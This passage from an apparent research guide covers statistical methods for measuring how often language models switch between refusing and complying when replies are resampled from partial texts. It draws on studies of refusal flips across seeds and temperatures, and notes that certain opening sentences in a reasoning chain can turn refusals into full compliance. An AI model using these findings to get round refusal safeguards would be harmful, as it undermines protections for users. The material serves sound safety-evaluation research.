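If the base path is also greedy, restarting from any of its prefixes reproduces the rest of the same text, so 500 prefixes give 500 copies of one outcome. A formula fitted to greedy runs from many different prompts could still predict which prompts the model refuses by default, but it could not distinguish a switch probability of 0.05 from one of 0.45, because both states would have the same label.

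Repeated greedy runs sometimes produce different text because of the same rounding differences that occur between cached and recomputed states. On a shared GPU, the rounding can also vary with the other requests in the batch. The frequency of these text changes depends on the hardware and workload, so researchers shouldn't treat it as a switch probability.

### How often refusals flip between runs

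*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much refusals vary with the random seed and the temperature. It used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies, with top-p and top-k truncation switched off. (Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens.) A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

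A request flips at a given temperature if its five replies don't all receive the same label. The table gives the percentage of requests that flipped.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The average rose from 7.8% at $T=0$ to 19.4% at $T=1$, though almost all of the increase for Qwen 3 8B came by $T=0.3$. Across the 20 replies to each request, 18.4% to 27.7% of requests flipped, depending on the model.

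Compliance did not rise with the number of flips. The average compliance rate was lowest at $T=1$, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects this may be because replies were less coherent and failed to engage with the request. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were the least stable category, and requests about self-harm the most stable. Part of the instability comes from flips between refusals and partial answers. Counting partial answers as compliance reduced the average flip rate across all 20 replies from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals reduced it to 11.4%.

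A flip rate is much less precise than a switch probability. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, the request would flip in about 23% of sets of five replies and 64% of sets of 20. With a 25% chance of compliance, it would flip in 76% of sets of five. The rate depends on the number of seeds, and it doesn't distinguish a request that the model almost always refuses from one that it answers half the time. Five replies are enough to show that many refusals vary, but too few to estimate the probability for any one request.

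The flips at $T=0$ have two sources other than sampling. The first is numerical variation, which can change the generated text between runs. Llama gave identical text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The second is the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and could give the same text different labels. Among requests with five identical replies, the labels still disagreed for 1 of 643 with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5, so the judge alone caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at $T=0$.

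The true number is probably higher. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would produce about 51 flips by itself, although requests with identical replies may not be typical of the rest. Larsen couldn't separate the two sources for the other two models. Separating them would require deterministic settings in the GPU software and a deterministic judge. Judge errors also matter when replies are sampled, because random errors make a switch probability of 0 look like a small positive one.

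### Refusals at high temperatures

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. They recorded each model's greedy reply, then sampled ten replies at each temperature to every prompt that the model had refused. Three judge models labelled the replies by majority vote, and a separate detector flagged incoherent text.

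At $T=2$, an average of 91.9% of the sampled replies were still coherent refusals, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across models and the three prompt sets. The lowest share came from Qwen3.8-27B on one prompt set, where it fell from 94.5% at $T=1$ to 92.8% at $T=1.5$ and 84.0% at $T=2$, so most of the drop occurred between $T=1.5$ and $T=2$.

The researchers also counted the refused prompts that had at least one coherent non-refusal among their ten replies. This share ranged from 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B to 17.2% for Qwen2.5-7B at $T=1$, and from 14.5% for Gemma-4-12B to 38.2% for Gemma-4-E4B at $T=2$. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each draw, about 57% of prompts would have had at least one such reply in ten. Incoherent replies explain some of the difference, because they count as lost refusals but not as coherent non-refusals. But the gap suggests that the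 losses are concentrated in a minority of prompts whose switch probabilities are well away from 0 and 1. For the remaining prompts, nearly all sampled replies would be refusals even at $T=2$.

For Llama-3.1-8B at $T=1$, 23.6% of requests flipped in Larsen's study, whereas only 3.2% of refused prompts had a non-refusal among ten replies in Howard and colleagues' study. The studies used different prompts, labels, judges and samplers, and Howard and colleagues considered only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. Llama's usual top-p setting of 0.9 produced incoherent text in 70.5% of replies at $T=1.5$ and 99.97% at $T=2$, because high temperatures give unlikely tokens so much probability that the nucleus grows to include many of them. For Llama, the researchers therefore switched to a truncation method that adapts to how spread out the distribution is. The other six models kept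 their recommended settings, which included various top-p and top-k values. Because these settings differ, comparisons of refusal rates between models, such as those at $T=2$, are less reliable than comparisons between temperatures within one model.

On prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 43% of its samples at $T=2$ departed from the greedy wording within the first four tokens. About half of these no longer matched any known refusal opening, and the rest refused in other words. Sparse autoencoder features associated with refusal were active less often in the first few reply tokens at $T=2$ than at $T=1$, while control features were active as often as before. Temperature affects which prefixes the model writes, and so which activations a researcher collects, although it doesn't change the activations on a fixed prefix.

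The method the paper is named after protects refusals by starting each reply greedily. If the opening keeps matching a known refusal, the system returns the greedy reply; otherwise it discards the opening and samples from the prompt at the high temperature. This raised the average share of refusals preserved at $T=2$ to 98.3%. A resampling study can treat this procedure as another sampler, but on prompts answered greedily, every switch probability is 0 or 1 because the reply is fixed.

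### Reusing counts from another temperature

Having drawn continuations at one temperature, a researcher might hope to calculate the switch probability at another without generating more text. In principle this is possible. A continuation $c$ sampled at $T_0$ receives a weight equal to its probability at the new temperature $T_1$ divided by its probability at the old one:

$$w(c) = \prod_t \frac{p_{T_1}(c_t \mid s, c_{<t})}{p_{T_0}(c_t \mid s, c_{<t})}, \qquad \hat q_{T_1} = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

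This is importance sampling, which is also useful for finding rare outcomes. It requires the logits at every sampled token, and every token possible at $T_1$ must have been possible in the original run. Counts from top-p sampling can't be used to estimate how often an outcome would occur without truncation, because the sample is missing the continuations that top-p removed.

The weight is a product with one factor per token, so over a long text, small differences multiply until a few continuations carry nearly all the weight. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, measures how many equally weighted continuations the sample is equivalent to.

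Suppose every token is a choice between probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and the researcher wants to reweight continuations sampled at $T=1$ to estimate results at $T=0.7$. The weight is multiplied by 1.037 each time the continuation takes the likely token and by 0.294 each time it takes the unlikely one. Each token therefore multiplies the average squared weight by about 1.026. The effective sample size is 77% of the number drawn after 10 tokens and about 7% after 100. After 500 tokens, more than 400,000 continuations would give an effective sample size of about one. Real texts contain many nearly certain tokens, which add little variance, so the effective sample size may fall more slowly, but it still falls exponentially.

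Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) observed such a collapse in a related problem in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They examined a sampler that generates 64 texts in parallel and weights them to favour likely whole texts. The effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the variance of the log-weights grew in proportion to length. The sampler targets a sharpened distribution over whole texts, which differs from an ordinary low temperature, but its weights are also products over tokens. The collapse happened even though a suitable temperature for generating the texts removes the variance due to the choice of each token, as Azizi and colleagues proved. The remaining variance comes from the different prefixes that the texts reach.

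Reweighting is therefore reasonable for answers of a few tokens or for very small changes in temperature. For a page of reasoning, drawing new continuations at the new temperature is simpler and usually far more accurate.

### Which settings to use

Matching the deployed settings is the right choice for estimating how often users will see an outcome. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) did this in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, where they trained a model to predict whether another model would repeat its answer. They ran the target model ten times on each prompt with its recommended temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, and used the frequencies as training labels. However, recommended settings often concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, which can make switches rare. At a state with a switch probability of 0.003, about 95% of sets of 16 continuations would contain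 no switch. Truncation would also turn some small probabilities into exact zeros, which a logistic formula can approach but never reach.

Sampling at $T=1$ without truncation gives the distribution that the model computes. No continuation is excluded by a cut-off, and two researchers using the same model estimate the same quantity. Talwar and colleagues switched off top-p, top-k and repetition penalties for a similar reason, to keep the distribution unaltered. But long texts sampled at $T=1$ contain more unlikely tokens than users would normally see, and may end in mistakes that are rare in deployment. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) found that higher temperatures also spread probability over more answers to reasoning problems and delay when a model settles on one.

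A third approach is to sample at several temperatures and make $T$ an input to the switch coordinate. The reversal example suggests a simple form,

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a(z) + \frac{b(z)}{T}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are functions of the chosen features $z$. It is exact for both single-token examples. It can only rise or only fall as the temperature increases, however, so it can't reproduce the peaked curves that Orly and colleagues found, and a study covering a wide range would need further terms. It also multiplies the cost by the number of temperatures.

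In molecular simulation, Jung and colleagues trained a committor model on 2,225 transition paths of methane and water forming a crystal, recorded at four temperatures. The model's inputs were the temperature and 22 descriptors of the molecules, and temperature proved the most important. Its predictions were still satisfactory at a temperature left out of the training data. According to the formula they extracted from the model, only the size of the crystal nucleus determined whether it would grow at low temperatures, while the number of water cages of a particular shape mattered more at higher temperatures. A switch coordinate for text might likewise need different features at different temperatures, but no comparable experiment on a language model seems to exist.

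There also seems to be no direct test of whether a coordinate fitted at one temperature predicts outcome frequencies at another. The activations on a fixed prefix are the same at every temperature, so a coordinate without $T$ as an input gives the same prediction at all of them. If the switch probability changes with temperature, that prediction must be wrong at some temperatures. The coordinate could still rank states correctly if changing the temperature preserved the order of their switch probabilities. But the sixty-token example shows that the order can change, since a state with many unlikely routes to an outcome can rank above another at $T=1$ and below it at $T=0.5$.

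The nearest evidence comes from Howard and colleagues, who trained a logistic classifier on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. For each of the seven models, its score ranked a refused prompt above an answered one at least 99.2% of the time, and they used it to choose between greedy and sampled replies at all three temperatures. But the greedy reply doesn't depend on the temperature, so this didn't test whether the classifier could predict refusal frequencies at $T=2$. Most greedy refusals remain refusals at that temperature, which suggests that such a classifier would often predict the majority outcome but doesn't show whether it would predict the probability.

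Without such tests, a sensible default is to fit the coordinate to continuations drawn at $T=1$ without truncation, then check it against a smaller set drawn at the deployed settings. The records for both sets should include the temperature, every truncation rule and the order in which the software applies them, any repetition or presence penalty, and the maximum length. The maximum length is easy to overlook. Larsen allowed 512 tokens per reply and Howard and colleagues allowed 128, and a reply that starts helpfully but turns into a refusal at token 200 would look like compliance under the shorter limit.

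## Choosing which states to sample from

Most prefixes of most texts have a switch probability close to 0 or 1. Once a reply has opened with "I'm sorry, but I can't", a researcher could sample sixteen continuations from each of twenty evenly spaced later points and get only refusals. These samples take as much compute to collect as any others, but they provide little information about how the switch probability depends on the model's activations.

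Reasoning models are an extreme case. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt they sampled five chains of thought, then five final replies from each chain, and scored every reply for compliance from 0 to 1. With GPT-OSS-20B, replies that shared a chain of thought had an average standard deviation of only 0.003. The outcome was therefore nearly always decided by the end of that model's reasoning, so a study of its refusals would need to sample from earlier states.

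### What one continuation reveals

The chance that two continuations from the same state end differently, $2q(1-q)$, is largest at $q=0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends.

The same product measures how much a continuation reveals about the log-odds $f = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, the quantity a switch coordinate predicts. The log-likelihood of one outcome is $Yf - \ln(1+e^f)$, and its slope with respect to $f$ is $Y - q$. The Fisher information is the expected square of that slope,

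$$I(f) = E[(Y-q)^2] = q(1-q)$$

and its inverse sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate.

| Switch probability | Chance that two continuations differ | Information about the log-odds per continuation | Chance that 16 continuations all end the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00003 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
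| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

When estimating the log-odds of a switch, one continuation from a state with $q=0.5$ gives about as much information as 25 from a state with $q=0.01$. But for a fixed number of continuations, the error in the estimate of $q$ is largest at $q=0.5$, so a plot of $q$ along a text is most precise where the outcome is nearly certain.

### How far the switch probability can move

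The switch probability is a martingale, meaning that its expected change at each token is zero, only if the base path comes from the same sampler as the continuations. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, gives a version of this property that is easy to check. The probability of success from the prompt equals the average probability of success over prefixes of any fixed length, if the model samples those prefixes itself. A researcher with many base paths for one prompt can therefore compare their average switch probability at token 50 with the value at the prompt. The average must include texts that ended before token 50, with their final value of 0 or 1.

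The property also limits the total amount of movement. Since the expected value of $q_{t+1}$ is $q_t$, the expected squared step equals the expected fall in $q(1-q)$:

$$E[(q_{t+1}-q_t)^2 \mid s_t] = q_t(1-q_t) - E[q_{t+1}(1-q_{t+1}) \mid s_t]$$

Summing over the text cancels the intermediate terms. If the outcome is certain by the end, the last term is zero and

$$E\Big[\sum_t (q_{t+1}-q_t)^2\Big] = q_0(1-q_0)$$

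Augenblick and Rabin derived this identity in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019) to test whether people change their beliefs rationally. Their example is the probability of getting two heads from two fair coins, which starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, for a total squared movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is $\frac14 \times \frac34$.

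A text that starts with a 25% chance of refusal therefore has an expected total of 0.1875, whether it is 50 tokens long or 5,000. Each step of 0.2 or more adds at least 0.04 to the total, and the expected total never exceeds 0.25, so a text can contain at most about six such steps on average. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, prove a related result about errors in predicting individual tokens. Their total, however, equals the expected sum of $1-p(y_t)$, where $p(y_t)$ is the probability of each token the model wrote, so it keeps growing as long as the wording remains uncertain, even if the outcome is already settled.

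### Using the identity to check a data set

The identity holds for any set of checkpoints along a text, so it also applies to a study that resamples every 16 tokens. But sampling noise makes the estimated probabilities move even when the true ones stay constant. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the same test to beliefs reported by language model agents, notes that independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $2\sigma^2$ to each squared step. With 16 continuations per checkpoint and a switch probability of 0.25, this is about 0.023 per step, so eight steps of pure noise would add 0.1875, as much as all the real movement expected in the text.

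Sampling noise biases the squared difference between the two states in a step. A researcher can remove this bias by subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance at each state. An unbiased estimate is $\hat q(1-\hat q)/(n-1)$, where $\hat q$ is the observed share among $n$ continuations. The initial uncertainty also needs a small correction, from $\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)$ to $\frac{n}{n-1}\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)$.

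Augenblick and Rabin recommend comparing averages only when total movement in the data is at least 3, because collections of very small movements can produce false alarms. For texts that start at a probability of 0.25, this means about 16 base paths. The comparison also works within parts of a text. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) regressed average movement on average uncertainty reduction in separate time windows of betting and options markets. Rational beliefs would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, but the market estimates differed from both. A similar regression could show whether a problem in a resampling study lies early or late in the texts.

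Excess movement suggests overreaction in a person or a market, but for resampled switch probabilities the identity is a theorem, so a failure suggests a mistake in the procedure. The researcher may have generated the base path at one temperature and the continuations at another, or the software may have counted the maximum length from the restart point, which would give continuations from later prefixes more room to finish.

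Choosing base paths by how they ended also breaks the identity. In the first section's example, the next token was "Unfortunately" with probability 0.2, which raised the switch probability from 0.25 to 0.95. The other tokens lowered it to 0.075 on average. Among texts that end in refusal, "Unfortunately" comes next 76% of the time. If the other tokens all lead to 0.075, the average switch probability in those texts jumps from 0.25 to 0.74 in one step. The estimate at each prefix is still valid, but the shape of the average curve partly reflects the selection.

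### Where the movement occurs

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* tested GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. It used greedy decoding for the base paths. At each position, it took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 completions from each, using about a million tokens per base path. It then fitted a statistical model that detects abrupt changes in the outcome distribution.

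The share of texts with at least one abrupt change depended strongly on the task. It was 63% when GPT-3.5 had to join the last letters of four names, 43% for exam questions from MMLU, and about 30% for the two sets of maths problems and for HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. It was 7% for short stories and zero for tracking a coin flip. In most texts without an abrupt change, the model was confident of one outcome throughout.

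The position of the changes also varied by task. They clustered early in the letter task and in the middle for HotpotQA and the maths problems, with another group near the end for the letter task, MMLU and one of the maths sets. In one HotpotQA text, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely answer until token 34, where the model named Mia Sara as the actress born on a certain date and the distribution collapsed onto her. In a maths problem, an abrupt change came where the model chose between an opening bracket and the word "by".

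A greedy base path is not a random draw from the sampler, so these curves don't have to satisfy the martingale identity. The paper's formula also weights each sampled completion by its own probability, which counts likely wordings twice. The positions of the large jumps are more informative than the exact heights of the curves.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues avoided the first problem by sampling both base paths and continuations at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. They studied sixteen open models on three sets of maths problems and one of science questions, drawing 16 continuations every 16 tokens. They defined commitment time as the fraction of the text after which one answer keeps a probability of at least 0.8 until the end. Its standard deviation was 0.32 among texts by the same model on the same task, compared with 0.16 between models and 0.07 between tasks. So a single position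 chosen from a pilot study, such as 40% of the way through, will not suit every text.

The finding that answers settle later at higher temperatures comes from comparing four models on grade-school maths at temperatures of 0.2 and 1. The distribution also moved more per step at the higher temperature. The comparison is descriptive, and the temperature changed for the base paths as well as the continuations, so it doesn't show how temperature affects the switch probability at a fixed prefix. Some of the extra movement may also be noise. With 16 continuations, two estimates of an unchanging probability of 0.5 differ by 0.14 on average, and by less as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Any setting that leaves answers less certain will therefore appear to produce more movement.

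To study refusals, Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled continuations from two of their models ten times after each sentence of reasoning. For each model, they used 32 prompts on which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, the variation in outcomes often collapsed after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to reason about safety policies through reinforcement learning, the variation declined gradually.

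They then tried different opening sentences on the distilled model, with 15 continuations each. On a request about identity theft, an opening that began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to an average compliance score of 0.98, while one that began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" led to 0.00. A second model distilled from the same teacher scored 1.00 and 0.13. For prompts like this, the undecided states lie between the end of the prompt and the first full stop. This pattern may not hold for refusals in general, because the researchers had selected prompts on which the reasoning changed the outcome.

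### Rules for picking prefixes

Even spacing gives an undistorted picture of how the switch probability develops, and it suits the martingale check. It is inefficient for fitting a coordinate, because most of the continuations start from states where the outcome is already decided. Neighbouring prefixes also overlap heavily, so 40 states from one text provide less information than 40 states from 40 prompts.

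Sampling only at sentence boundaries reduces the number of states and makes the results easy to read, since each change can be attributed to a particular sentence. But it would have missed everything of interest within the distilled model's opening sentence. It also restricts the activations to those at the ends of sentences, and a coordinate fitted to those may not work mid-sentence.

Choosing positions where the next token is uncertain needs no extra sampling. High entropy in the next-token distribution is a poor sign of an important choice, however, because a model can hesitate between "but" and "however" without any effect on the ending. Low entropy is more useful, as a reason to skip a position. Let $p_v$ be the probability of the token the model wrote, $q_v$ the switch probability after it, and $q_{\text{other}}$ the average switch probability after the alternatives. Then

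$$q_v - q = (1-p_v)(q_v - q_{\text{other}})$$

so the switch probability cannot move by more than $1-p_v$. A token with a probability of 0.95 changes it by at most 0.05. Adding up $1-p_v$ over a stretch of text, the same sum that Zhu and colleagues use, gives an upper limit on the movement within it. A researcher can skip any stretch where this limit is small. In freely worded text the sum grows quickly and the rule saves little.

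Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) illustrates the difference between unlikely tokens and important ones. It shows a GPT-4o solution to a maths problem, with the success probability estimated from 529 continuations after each token. The success probability started at 0.31, and two tokens changed it by at least 0.2. Those two had token probabilities of 0.31 and 0.12, while many of the tokens with probabilities below 0.1 changed the success probability much less.

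The report's method for finding such tokens, Pivotal Token Search, compares the success probabilities at the two ends of a segment of text. If they differ by at least a set threshold, it splits the segment and repeats the comparison on each part. This concentrates sampling around the jumps, but the search skips a segment in which the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and returns to 0.3, because the probabilities at its two ends are equal.

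These rules can also be used to choose states off the base path. At a decisive token, a researcher can substitute an alternative that the model didn't write and resample from there, as *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* does. The original and alternative prefixes differ by a single token but may have very different switch probabilities, so they are a demanding test for a coordinate. Both prefixes are on-policy if the alternative token had a reasonable probability under the model.

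### Concentrating near 0.5 or covering the whole range

The sampled states should cover a range of $q$, even though the information formula seems to favour sampling only where $q$ is near 0.5. A coordinate has to predict how the log-odds change with the features, and we can't estimate this from states that all have the same log-odds. Suppose that $f = a + bz$ for a single feature $z$. If every state had $q=0.5$, they would all have the same value of $z$, and we couldn't estimate $b$. With several features, these states would lie on a plane. We could estimate how the plane is tilted, but not how quickly the switch probability changes on either side of it.

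With two groups of states, the estimate of $b$ is most precise when one group is near $q=0.08$ and the other is near $q=0.92$. Each continuation there provides less than a third of the information about $f$ that it would at $q=0.5$, but the wide separation more than compensates for this loss. This design assumes that the relationship is a straight line, and detecting a bend would require states in between.

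Chemists have faced the same trade-off. Two-way shots from points with a committor near 0.5 yield the most transition paths. *Estimating Committor Functions via Deep Adaptive Sampling on Rare Transition Paths* (2025) reports that concentrating training points in the transition region significantly improved the accuracy of a learned committor. *Learning reaction coordinates via cross-entropy minimization* instead uses points chosen to cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

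The adaptive loop developed by Jung and colleagues combines the two aims. A neural network fitted to the outcomes so far predicts the committor, the predictions guide the choice of new shooting points, and the new outcomes are added to the fit. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to the rotation of a bond in retinal, the light-sensitive molecule in the eye. The barrier to rotation is so high that almost every arrangement of the atoms has a committor close to 0 or 1, much like a text whose outcome is already decided.

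They favoured points near the transition state but spread the selection roughly evenly over the log-odds, from −20 to 20. Committor values from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore received about as many points as values from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the 32,727 paths, 9.1% were transitions. They could have raised that share, but they expected that doing so would make the paths more alike and the learned committor less accurate away from the transition state. In a check on 442 independent structures, the network's predictions were highly accurate for committors from 0.02 to 0.98.

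*Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* trains the committor model on configurations from many ranges of predicted committor values, starting with a set that includes both end states. It generates shooting points with predicted values near 0.5 only after training, to collect transition paths.

No published study appears to have run this loop on a language model. A text version could start by sampling a few continuations from evenly spaced prefixes across many prompts and fitting a rough coordinate to the results. It could then use that coordinate to choose new prefixes in equal numbers from bands of predicted log-odds. The log-odds range should be much narrower than in chemistry, perhaps −3 to 3, which corresponds to probabilities of about 0.05 to 0.95. Outside that range, a modest number of continuations would usually all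 end the same way. Limiting the number of states per prompt would keep a few long texts with uncertain outcomes from dominating the data. Some prefixes should still come from outside the loop, because a poor first coordinate could assign extreme values to a whole class of states whose outcomes are still uncertain, and the loop would then never sample them again.

### Selecting on the state or on the outcome

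Choosing states by their text, activations or predicted switch probability doesn't change the probability $q(s)$ that a new continuation from state $s$ refuses. If the coordinate is correctly specified, meaning that $q(s)$ depends on the chosen features exactly as the formula assumes, unequal selection affects the precision of the fit but doesn't bias it, at least in large samples.

A real coordinate will leave out some information that affects switching, so its predictions will depend on which states are sampled. For example, two kinds of prompt might produce the same feature values but have switch probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. A sample with equal numbers of each gives a prediction of 0.4, while one with three times as many of the second kind gives 0.5. If researchers record each state's probability of being sampled, they can weight the states back to their natural frequencies.

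Selecting states by their observed outcomes distorts even a correctly specified fit. For example, discarding all states whose continuations ended the same way removes evidence that some states are nearly decided, even though each of those states provides little information individually. With four continuations at $q=0.1$, the outcomes are mixed about 34% of the time, and the average share of refusals in those mixed cases is 0.29. At $q=0.9$, the average share is 0.71. The true log-odds are −2.2 and 2.2, but the log-odds calculated from these average shares are −0.9 and 0.9, so the fitted coordinate would be far too flat.

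Outcome selection is easy to correct when the chance of keeping a continuation depends only on its own outcome. For example, if refusals are rare, a researcher might keep every refusal but only a random tenth of the other continuations. This adds $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, to the log-odds of refusal at every state. In a logistic fit, the shift changes only the constant term, so subtracting $\ln 10$ from that term restores the right probabilities.

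### When first estimates decide the selection

Selecting states by a first estimate of $q$ is a milder case of selection on outcomes, and it causes regression to the mean. Some states have a first estimate near 0.5 only by luck, and new continuations from them will give estimates closer to 0 or 1.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' rule for selecting prompts shows how large the effect can be. They required the standard deviation of reply scores to be at least 0.43 across all replies to a prompt and to average at most 0.03 within each chain of thought. If every reply scored 0 or 1 and all replies from the same chain had the same score, the rule would accept only prompts on which two or three of the five chains ended in compliance. A prompt where each chain has a 10% chance of compliance would then pass about 8% of the time, compared with about 62% for a prompt where each chain has a 50% chance.

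Suppose there are 2,000 prompts of the first kind and 200 of the second. About 162 of the first and 125 of the second would pass, so most of the selected prompts would be nearly decided. The first five chains for the selected prompts would comply 45% of the time, but new chains would comply only 27% of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues drew fresh continuations after each sentence, so this error doesn't affect their curves, though some of the 32 prompts were probably less balanced than they first appeared.

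Searching for the largest jumps has the same weakness. Even if the switch probability stayed at 0.5 throughout a text, consecutive estimates from 16 continuations each would differ by at least 0.2 about a fifth of the time. Sampling new continuations on both sides of a suspected jump gives an unbiased estimate of its size.

The first counts can still be used to fit a coordinate. The likelihood remains valid if it includes the first counts from every state, selected or not, because the unselected states contain the matching evidence that extreme values are common. Keeping the first counts only for the selected states creates the bias, so the safe choices are to keep them for all states or for none.

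## Turning each continuation into an outcome

A count such as "4 refusals in 16" depends on the rule that sorts finished texts into outcomes and on how accurately a program or judge applies it. Labelling mistakes carry over into the counts, and drawing more continuations doesn't remove them.

### One label for every continuation

Each text the model could produce should get exactly one label. A simple way to ensure this is to check the labels in a fixed order and assign the first that fits.

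| Order | Label | Assign it when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut off | Generation stopped at the length limit |
| 2 | Unparsable | The text is empty, incoherent or unrelated to the request |
| 3 | Refusal | The reply contains none of the help requested |
| 4 | Compliance | The reply contains all of the help requested, with or without warnings |
| 5 | Partial help | The reply contains some of the help requested |

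The check for the length limit comes first because an unfinished text can look finished. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a judge model that reasoned before answering hit its token limit in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, and the parser still extracted an answer from them.

"Partial" means different things in different studies. Larsen used it for limited information with caveats. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a partial refusal can be a reply that follows the instruction but adds a disclaimer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts even partial help as compliance. The table settles most of these cases by classifying replies by how much help they contain, regardless of tone. Others need a written rule, such as replies that only ask for clarification.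 These would be refusals under the table, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* labels them ambiguous if the request was harmless but underspecified.

### Where partial answers go

In Larsen's study, one request for copyrighted text received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant answers. The share of refusals is 0.10 if partial answers count as compliance and 0.65 if they count as refusals. These 20 replies were sampled at four different temperatures, so neither figure is the switch probability of a single state.

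Keeping the outcomes separate avoids the choice. If outcome $j$ has probability $q_j$ and occurs $k_j$ times in $n$ continuations, the counts follow the multinomial distribution:

$$P(k_1, \dots, k_m \mid n, q) = \frac{n!}{k_1! \cdots k_m!} \prod_j q_j^{k_j}$$

Partial answers are worth counting separately from refusals when they are common or might have a different internal cause. A researcher can merge two categories later, but splitting one means labelling all the texts again. If a category has only a handful of cases, it makes sense to merge it with another before the fit.

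Unparsable and cut-off texts also belong in the total. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues gave unparsable outputs their own null category in each answer distribution. Dropping these texts changes the estimated quantity from the probability of refusal to the probability of refusal among readable, finished texts. That is a ratio of two probabilities, and it doesn't have to satisfy the martingale property that each outcome's probability satisfies.

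### Ways of assigning the label

For maths problems and multiple-choice questions, a program can extract the final answer and convert equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, to the same label. This takes very little compute and always gives the same label to the same text. It fails when the model uses an unexpected format, or when the program picks up a number from the middle of the working. A high failure rate often suggests that the length limit is cutting responses off. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used a limit of 1,024 tokens, 9.8% of responses had no extractable answer, and almost all of these were cut off.

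Keyword rules detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a standard list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies the list flagged as refusals, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. Longer lists cause more compliant replies to be labeled as refusals. The list in *SafeSteer* (2026) includes "illegal" and "not recommended", which a compliant reply might use in a warning. Most such lists also flag a reply that opens with an apology and then complies. If the apology is in the prefix and the rule searches the whole reply, every continuation from that state is labeled a refusal, even those that comply.

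Classifiers trained on labelled replies do better than phrase matching. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A fine-tuned classifier in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* had a kappa of 0.80 with the human consensus, about the same as the 0.81 between the two annotators. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on replies to 450 prompts, the WildGuard classifier agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% and phrase matching on 90.0%. The replies on which the annotators disagreed included some that asked for clarification and some that admitted a limitation and then gave some help.

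A language-model judge can apply written rulings, so it suits outcomes that no existing classifier covers. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge's labels of whether a model had complied matched human labels on 95 of 100 replies. The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. The panel of three judges in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* matched the human majority on 45 of 50 replies. In all five errors, the panel labelled the reply a refusal and the human majority did not, though the humans split two to one on each. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels (kappa 0.62), but their labels gave refusal rates of 87% and 80% on the same 35,005 replies. Judges can also decline to label a reply, as the one in *SomaliBench Eval* did for 34 of 800 replies, which a native speaker then labelled by hand.

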